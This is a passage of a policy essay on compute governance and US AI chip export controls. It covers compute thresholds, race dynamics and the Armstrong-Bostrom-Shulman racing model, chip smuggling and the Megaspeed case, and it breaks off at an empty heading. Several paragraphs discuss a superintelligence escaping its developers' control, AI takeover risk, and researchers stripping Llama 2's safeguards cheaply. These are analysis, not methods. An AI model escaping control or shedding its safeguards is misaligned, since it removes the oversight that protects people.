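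Supporters of compute governance reply that the most capable models still need more compute every year. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a dangerous new ability will probably appear first in a very large model from one of a few companies. Regulators can examine it there, and society has some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. Sastry and colleagues want the leading models to help build defences during that time. That time may be short, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest.

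Governments could also lower the threshold as methods improve, as *The Closing Window* recommends. To keep up with a sixfold reduction each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The rule would then cover many more developers, including some with far less money for lawyers and testing. Regulators would also have to monitor more chips, because smaller clusters could train models above the threshold.

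The approach would fail altogether if a single gaming GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A GPU with a peak speed of 2 × 10^14 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, would complete about 2.5 × 10^21 operations in a year, or one 40,000th of 10^26. Efficiency gains would close that gap in about ten years if the compute required halved every eight months, in about six years if it fell sixfold each year, and in less than three years if it fell sixtyfold each year.

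These dates are probably too early. They ignore the GPU's limited memory, and they assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that small runs benefit less. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but the gain may have been only about 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 operations. Such models are tiny, however, and the experiments are weaker evidence about runs of 10^22 or 10^24 operations, on which the argument over thresholds depends.

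Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, and a similar model might help someone design a pathogen. The 2023 order therefore had a separate threshold for biological models. Altering an existing model can take even less compute. In 2023, researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 with one GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance cannot cover such cases and that governments need other tools for them.

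### When models use more compute to answer

Training-compute thresholds also rest on the assumption that a model's abilities are mostly settled by the end of training. Since late 2024 the leading models have been "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that using more compute for these steps improves performance. Two users of the same model can therefore get different capabilities from it, and a model just below the threshold might outperform one above it if given more time to work.

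Ho and colleagues found that in the year after September 2024 frontier models did slightly better than the earlier trend predicted, and they think reasoning models are the likely reason. Part of that improvement came from training, because developers teach models to reason by rewarding correct answers. California's law counts this training towards its 10^26 threshold, so the shift to reasoning models has weakened the threshold less than it might seem. The law does not count the compute that customers use when they run the models.

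Chips remain a useful point of control for large-scale inference. A company that runs millions of copies of a model needs many chips, and a cloud provider can see and limit the company's use of them. The November rule therefore restricts compute for running advanced models as well as for training them.

A single user is much harder to detect. A model uses about two operations per parameter to produce each token, so one with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens, as much text as several long novels. One H100 working at 4% of its top speed could do that in under an hour and a half, although a model of this size may need several chips to hold its weights. Use this small would go unnoticed under any realistic reporting rule. Compute governance can limit how many people or AI agents use a dangerous model at once, but it can't stop one user who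 already has the weights.

### Factories at home and supply chains abroad

Industrial policy affects how much chip regulation a government can enforce. The United States already claims authority over most advanced chips made abroad, because foundries use American tools. The November rule keeps that worldwide reach, and its data-centre controls cover American chips inside foreign products, however small their share of the product, according to Morrison Foerster.

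Legal authority is of limited use without access to records. US officials need help from TSMC and the Taiwanese government to check which chips the company made in Taiwan and who received them. For chips made in Arizona, they can use American courts to demand documents and enforce inspections. Factories in the US would therefore improve the government's ability to enforce its rules more than they would expand its legal authority. For now the gain is small because most of TSMC's advanced production is still in Taiwan.

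For reporting and customer checks, the location of data centres matters more than the location of chip factories. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so Congress could cover most of the world's supply with a domestic law, without waiting for new factories.

Subsidies may also make the supply chain less concentrated. If federal money helps Intel or Samsung compete with TSMC, regulators will have more foundries to watch. This makes their work only slightly harder as long as the foundries are in the United States or allied countries.

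A separate Chinese supply chain would be a bigger problem. Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting off a country's access to chips gives it a stronger reason to build a chip industry without American technology. China began building one before the controls, and Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. But if Chinese factories eventually make competitive AI chips with their own tools, American rules will not cover those chips, and any country that buys them could train large models without reporting to the US government. A worldwide system of compute governance would then need China's consent.

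## The view that chip policy speeds up a dangerous race

Many critics of American chip policy think it makes AI more dangerous and China's consent harder to get. Some say subsidies and talk of dominance speed up AI and leave less time for safety research. Others say each country's precautions alarm the other, so both develop AI faster. Still others say companies escape regulation once the government calls them vital to national security. Few critics make all of these arguments, and some support chip controls.

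### More compute and less time

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They think it could arrive soon after AI matches human experts, because AI would then speed up its own development. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers need time to work on this, and a country determined to be first has a reason to cut that time short.

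At the present rate of growth, if a policy doubled the compute for the largest training runs, each new size of model would also arrive about five months sooner, leaving safety researchers that much less time to prepare for it.

CHIPS grants have had nothing like that effect, because most of the factories are unfinished and TSMC would probably have built many of its plants somewhere else without the grants. Faster permits for data centres and power plants may do more to speed up AI, because companies can use these facilities sooner. Export controls mainly move compute from one country to another. While memory and packaging are scarce, a chip that Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China usually goes to a customer elsewhere. The argument about time is therefore stronger against help for data centres than against export controls.

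*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. It grants, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved very quickly, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement would also leave researchers less time to learn how to control the system.

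This argument is specifically against a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage over China without such a race, and most of the CHIPS programme is an effort of that kind. The argument applies more directly to the Action Plan's race for "global dominance", or to the government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project that a congressional commission recommended in 2024.

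### Precautions that look like threats

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Suppose Washington restricts chip sales to keep advanced AI out of the Chinese armed forces. Beijing sees an attempt to hold back its economy and army, and spends more on its own chips and AI. Washington takes the spending as proof that the restrictions were needed and tightens them. Both governments may want only security, but they end up developing AI faster and trusting each other less.

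Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's responses as a "snowball effect". The research firm expects a cornered China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that China doesn't understand what is at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The second is that the United States keeps its project secret, which would be difficult given the data centres, electricity and staff it would need. The third is that China believes it could still win, but then the race would be close and the American lead would leave little time for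 safety work. If they are right, a lead long enough to allow caution, such as the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for, might also be long enough to provoke an attack.

There is little evidence that such an attack would happen. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the players who were behind regularly went to war, but players in a game risk much less than governments do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless, and think many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They expect the risk of an attack to rise if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

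Critics also question whether China is in the race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even before any real race began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has since called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, and says the actual race to human-level AI is mostly between American companies (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

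Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, gives some evidence that China's government is not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. China's main AI plan is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. Its 2026 five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a national project would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a government might not announce a military programme.

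China's restraint may also come partly from its shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less money. More chips might therefore make them more willing to race. This possibility supports withholding chips, even if talk of dominance does harm.

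Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, but fear that the United States could provoke it to start. As one small sign of how this might happen, Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. Contributors to a Cambridge essay collection also warn that the idea of an arms race can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

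### When racing pays

The usual case for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this because racing raises the risk of disaster for the country that does it and makes its rival more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman propose a "trust dilemma" instead, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

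| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it should race too. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Let p be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when

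10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

With these payoffs, about an 11% chance of Chinese restraint is enough to make restraint the better choice for the United States. But Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers only to show the order of the outcomes. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the United States would need to think Chinese restraint more likely than not. So how much trust a country needs depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

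AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the related point that many people building AI quickly does not show that speed is in their interest, because they may be making a mistake.

### Companies too important to regulate

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, worries more about corporate power than about superintelligence. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that technology companies previously used the threat of China to oppose a federal data protection law and antitrust reforms. The government has since added subsidies, investment and export controls to help leading AI companies. AI Now argues that this support makes the companies "too strategically important" to fail and lets them describe any demand for accountability as a threat to the nation.

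Other critics describe similar effects. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) adds government contracts, weak antitrust enforcement, and AI investors who move into government jobs. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) connects predictions about AGI to Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed and that its backers justify as necessary to stay competitive.

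There is good evidence that companies use the argument. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules. Transformer also repeats a New Yorker report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI "Manhattan Project", and that he asked for billions of dollars. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

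There is less evidence that the race argument works against regulation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the state passed a narrower law on frontier models a year later, and New York and Illinois followed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States needed the ban to beat China, but it did not become law. Talk of a race has probably delayed and weakened some rules without stopping regulation altogether.

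Nvidia does not fit the argument well, because the government closely controls its exports. AI Now Institute acknowledges that the race has become a "double-edged sword" for companies such as Nvidia and Oracle, which lose sales because of the controls. But the controls do little to regulate how American companies use their chips.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor in Shenzhen, challenges the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that greater speed makes the country safer. Abiri questions the first because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But that gap is in test scores, and a small difference in scores can hide a lead of many months if the test is too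 easy for the best models. Abiri's objection to the second assumption, that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, relies largely on experience with environmental regulation and may not carry over to frontier AI.

### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical version of the racing argument is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

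- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets at any value between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is high, a team gains little by cutting precautions.
- s is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

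The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winning team's safety level, s.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.7 and 0.5, and have an enmity of 1. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The weaker team can beat that with a safety level just below 0.3, which gives it almost a 30% chance of success, whereas it values losing at 0. The stronger team therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.5. The weaker team could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. It gains nothing by going faster, so the stronger team wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

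In general, if the gap in capability is Δ and the leader's safety is s, the weaker team needs a safety level below s − Δ to win. If it loses, it gets the value of a rival's success, s(1 − e). It stops competing when s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the leader can choose

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with a gap of 0.2 and 20% with a gap of 0.8. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level the leader can maintain at the smaller gap rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%.

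Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk over all possible capabilities. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

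More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in every row, except that extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and a team without that knowledge has less reason to. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on µ and enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, for instance, the table shows less risk when they know everyone's. This is a reason to keep companies' compute reports confidential, so that a regulator learns how far each company has got but its rivals do not.

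### Wide and narrow gaps

Both supporters and critics of chip controls can use this model. A wide gap lets the leader be careful, as Anthropic and Aschenbrenner argue, and a narrow gap forces it to take risks, as critics of racing fear. The effect of a chip policy therefore depends largely on the gap it produces. Large sales of H200s to China would narrow the gap, and closing the loopholes in the controls would widen it. If spies stole the leader's weights, the gap and the leader's level of safety would both fall to zero.

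The risk of disaster depends on the gap between the leader and its closest rival, which is probably another American company. Suppose a Chinese developer is 0.2 behind the leading American one, with an enmity of 1, and a second American company is also 0.2 behind, with an enmity of 0.5. The Chinese developer then determines the risk, which is 80%. If export controls push the Chinese developer back to 0.8 behind, the risk falls only to 60%, because the second American company is still close. Lowering it to 20% would also require rules for American companies.

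Policies can also change enmity. Controls might widen the gap for a few years but lead China to start a national programme. That would make the rivalry more bitter and could later narrow the gap. The model cannot show which effect would be larger, because each team's capability is fixed and the race happens only once.

It also leaves out any harm that losing teams might do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a reason to worry about them. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits all helped to explain unsafe choices, in addition to people's general willingness to take risks. Volunteers in a game are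 a poor substitute for governments and large companies, but if real developers behave the same way, a wide lead could make the leader more careful and its rivals more reckless, and a reckless rival with a dangerous model could cause a disaster even if it came second.

### If only one country holds back

Supporters of racing reply that restraint by the United States alone would mostly help China. Katzke and Futerman concede that racing can be rational from a national point of view. In their example, American officials believe that a superintelligence built in the United States has a 10% chance of escaping control. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and they consider Chinese control of a superintelligence as bad as loss of control. Building it therefore seems less risky to them, so they build it.

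On the same numbers, restraint is safer for humanity as a whole. If a Chinese system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, the chance of an escape would be 2% (20% × 10%) if the United States held back and 10% if it went ahead. The numbers are invented, but they show how a choice that is reasonable for one government can increase the danger for everyone.

Another reply is that chip controls reduce the number of competitors, which usually lowers risk in the Oxford model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, so that terrorists and other dangerous groups cannot get them. The reply is a good argument for denying chips to such groups, but China already has too many chips and too large an industry of its own for controls to remove it from the race.

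Critics disagree about what the United States should do instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. In an executive summary that OwnYourAI reposted, it calls a US government race to build advanced AI "extremely dangerous". According to MIRI's *Summary*, the only acceptable course is to build an international "off switch", a way to monitor and restrict AI development everywhere, and then probably to use it. An off switch would almost certainly require controls on chips, so MIRI objects to racing rather than to the controls.

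*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also strongly prefers a deal with China and estimates that one would at least halve the risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of people. But the group considers even a race led by a committed US government safer than leaving the decisions to companies. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with other countries.

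The reply about restraint is strongest against a long American pause. It is much weaker against rules that cause only short delays, such as a safety test that delays a release by a month, especially if researchers can test one model while they train the next.

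## Do export controls slow China's AI?

Supporters of chip controls say they give the United States more time, and critics say they provoke China. Both assume that the controls make a real difference to Chinese AI. The easiest effect to test is whether China has less compute than it would have had without the controls. Chinese developers might get nearly as much out of fewer chips, so it also matters whether the controls make their models weaker. For safety, the most important effect is on the American lead in AI, measured in months.

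### How much compute China has

Epoch AI estimates that China had about 10% of the world's AI compute in early 2026, equal to roughly 1.5 million H100s, and that the United States had about seven times as much as China. The estimates are based largely on chip sales, so they are least reliable for chips smuggled into China.

Chinese factories supply a small part of the total. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for tighter controls, puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year. The head of BIS gave Congress the same number in June 2025, as an upper limit for that year. Huawei's main AI chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so 200,000 of them equal about 150,000 H100s. Other estimates were higher. Press reports in September 2025 said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, equal to about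 450,000 H100s.

The projection that Anthropic cites, in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, gives a similar answer. If the world's stock of 15 million H100-equivalents keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will gain about 34 million in 2026. Nvidia supplies at least half of that, or 17 million, so Huawei would produce 4% of 17 million, or about 700,000.

China would have to add far more than this, about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the year, to hold its 10% share. If it added only Huawei's chips, its share would fall to about 4%. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for capacity at the same factories.

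The Action Fund compares Huawei's 200,000 chips with an estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20s a year. This overstates the shortage for training. An H20 does only 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so 1.8 million H20s do as much as 270,000 H100s, which is less than twice Huawei's output. The comparison is fairer for inference, because the H20 has faster memory than Huawei's 910C.

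Manufacturing and memory both hold Huawei back. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to expose each layer several times, which is slow and spoils more chips. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processors from TSMC through other companies, enough for about a million 910Cs, which contain two each. TSMC has since cut off the suspected intermediary. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, but Huawei had already stockpiled foreign memory, and the Chinese company CXMT has been trying to make high-bandwidth memory itself.

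Restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory have kept Huawei from replacing the Nvidia chips that China can no longer buy freely, which is the best evidence that the controls reduce China's compute. The size of the reduction depends on how many chips still get into China.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody publishes a count of smuggled chips, and the main attempt to estimate the number is CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They argue that smuggling is likely because China has a long history of smuggling American technology, usually without penalties, and because Nvidia's chips are faster, more plentiful and have better software support than the legal alternatives.

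CNAS estimated the scale by combining public evidence with a probabilistic model, which puts a range on each uncertain quantity and calculates the range of possible totals. Its estimate for 2024 is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The Action Fund values that many chips at $5 billion to $7 billion. CNAS (2023) had expected only thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, even if Chinese buyers made a real effort.

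Later evidence fits the middle of the range better than the bottom. According to the Action Fund, smugglers got more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At about $43,000 a chip, the price its valuation implies, that is about 23,000 chips, or an annual rate of more than 90,000. In a November statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 people charged in six investigations under Trump, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. Even $2 billion would buy about 47,000 chips, and prosecutors presumably find only some of the smugglers. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect.

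To see how much these chips matter, take China's compute at the end of 2024. The world's stock was then about 4.5 million H100-equivalents (15 million ÷ 3.3). If China's share was already 10%, it had about 450,000. Suppose that this leaves out smuggled chips, and that each smuggled chip equals one H100. The median estimate then gives a smuggled share of

140,000 ÷ (450,000 + 140,000) = 24%.

With 10,000 smuggled chips the share is 2%, and with 300,000 it is 40%. The formula used earlier for the lead turns these shares into time. If compute alone sets the pace, the median estimate shortens the American lead by

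ln(590,000 ÷ 450,000) ÷ ln 5 = 0.17 years,

or two months. The high figure shortens it by nearly four months and the low one by only five days. The effect on frontier models could be larger, because China's legal stock includes many H20s, which are poor chips for training, while smugglers have every reason to carry the best.

### The Megaspeed case

The most prominent suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. Its head was Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China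 site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

By November 2025 the company had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia reported by Thairath Online. More than half of the about 136,000 chips were Blackwells.

Reuters has since reviewed internal records of 110 contracts and payments from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that Megaspeed spent less than that, because the total includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals. The largest hardware orders are for about 3,450 servers with H100s, 3,070 with H200s and 249 Blackwell systems. The prices suggest eight chips in each server and 72 in each Blackwell system, which would total about 70,000 chips. Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers filled.

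Much of the demand came from Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, made deals with Megaspeed for computing power in overseas data centres. The deals included a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems. US rules allowed much of this kind of renting until November 2026. Megaspeed's records do not identify the final users of the computing power or show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

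Megaspeed came under suspicion partly because it imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The extra chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in undeclared data centres.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation.

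On November 23, 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. Alibaba disputes the listing and denies that Apex illegally diverted chips. Days later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. If the report is right, restricted chips did reach China, though Huang's link to the data centre doesn't by itself prove that Megaspeed supplied them.

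Prosecutors went further in a December 8 indictment, announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, conspired with Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang to send servers with Nvidia chips to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers. They also allege that Shao financed the purchases and used his own companies to hide who the servers were for, and that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. According to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026), this is apparently the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

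The indictment charges three people but not the company, which has denied wrongdoing. Liaw is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives, according to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*. There is strong evidence that Megaspeed ordered and imported many chips, but no court has yet found that any of them went to China.

The legal distinction matters less for Chinese AI than for the defendants. If Alibaba used the chips in Malaysia, it could have trained much the same models as with chips in Shanghai. The main difference is that the United States can still cut off rented compute.

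### Huang's admission

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long insisted that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China. *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he no longer expressed that certainty when two House committees questioned him on December 1. In his prepared statement, he still said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". But Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that after 11 hours of questions, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had gone to China.

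Two days later Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he no longer denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He wrote that he had not believed it was doing so and that he wanted to find out what had happened.

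Huang and Nvidia deny wrongdoing. Huang testified that he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Nvidia says it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without a formal government warning. The new charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

The admission is more credible because it goes against Nvidia's interest in avoiding tighter controls. But it does not help estimate how many chips were smuggled. Republicans on the House committee said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold even to Megaspeed. He told the Senate that diversion probably happened through a "customer's customer's customer", which would also make the diverted chips hard for Nvidia to count.

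### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found in January 2026 that American companies had made every model at the frontier since 2023. The best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Anthropic's May estimate of "at least several months" is consistent with this.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so their real lead may be longer. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have less compute to build them with.

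As calculated earlier, the American advantage in compute would by itself predict a lead of about 15 months. A seven-month lead is what one would expect if American developers had only

5^(7/12) = 2.6

times as much compute as Chinese ones, instead of 7.2 times. Chinese developers have therefore made up for a shortage of nearly threefold, probably through some mix of distillation, efficiency, and smuggled or rented chips.

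Chinese AI developers nevertheless describe compute as a serious limit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained about the chip embargo in 2024, and in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, the company attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could spend huge amounts on research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% at most.

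Chinese executives have a motive to complain about the controls because they want to buy better chips. DeepSeek's report is more convincing because it attributes a specific weakness in a model to a specific cause. The Financial Times also reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. The controls have therefore probably weakened Chinese models, though by less than the difference in chips suggests.

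### DeepSeek's efficiency

DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Its V3 model roughly matched Llama 3.1, which Meta had released five months earlier, but took less than a tenth as much compute to train (about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, compared with 3.8 × 10^25).

Much of the saving came from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster than using 16 bits, and wrote software to compensate for the slow connections between its H800s. The company estimated that the final training run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

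This is good evidence that engineers can partly make up for weaker chips. It is weaker evidence that controls fail, because the first version of the controls allowed the H800s to be exported. The US government was also reportedly investigating whether the company had got around the controls (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025).

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs, since it was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. DeepSeek also published how it trained V3, so American companies could apply the same methods to far larger clusters. A method that doubles what every chip can do doesn't change the ratio between two countries' compute. It reduces the American advantage only if American companies don't adopt it, or if larger training runs benefit less from it.

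Efficiency does weaken the controls in another way. Each improvement reduces the number of chips China needs to reach a given dangerous capability, so the controls can only delay that capability.

### Rented chips and Chinese investment

Remote access to chips abroad is a bigger problem for the claim that the controls work. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

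Megaspeed's records give an idea of the possible scale. The price suggests that each of the 615 systems covered by Apex's deposit has 72 Blackwell chips. That would be about 44,000 chips, equal to some 100,000 H100s. This one contract would then provide about 7% as much compute as China had at home in early 2026, and more than a hundred times the amount that now requires a licence under the November rule. In all, Apex paid Megaspeed and other suppliers in the region about $4.2 billion in advance, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

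Before that rule, the controls reduced the amount of compute located in China more than the amount Chinese companies could use. But companies that rented compute abroad depended on suppliers that Washington could blacklist, and some had to keep sensitive data out of foreign data centres.

The controls may also have given China's own chip industry more money and customers. In May 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But China set up its first such fund in 2014, long before the controls on AI chips, so the controls can't have caused all of this spending.

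China's spending has not yet solved its problems with lithography and memory. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027. The investment may succeed in the 2030s, but a count of today's chips cannot show whether it will.

### China without the controls

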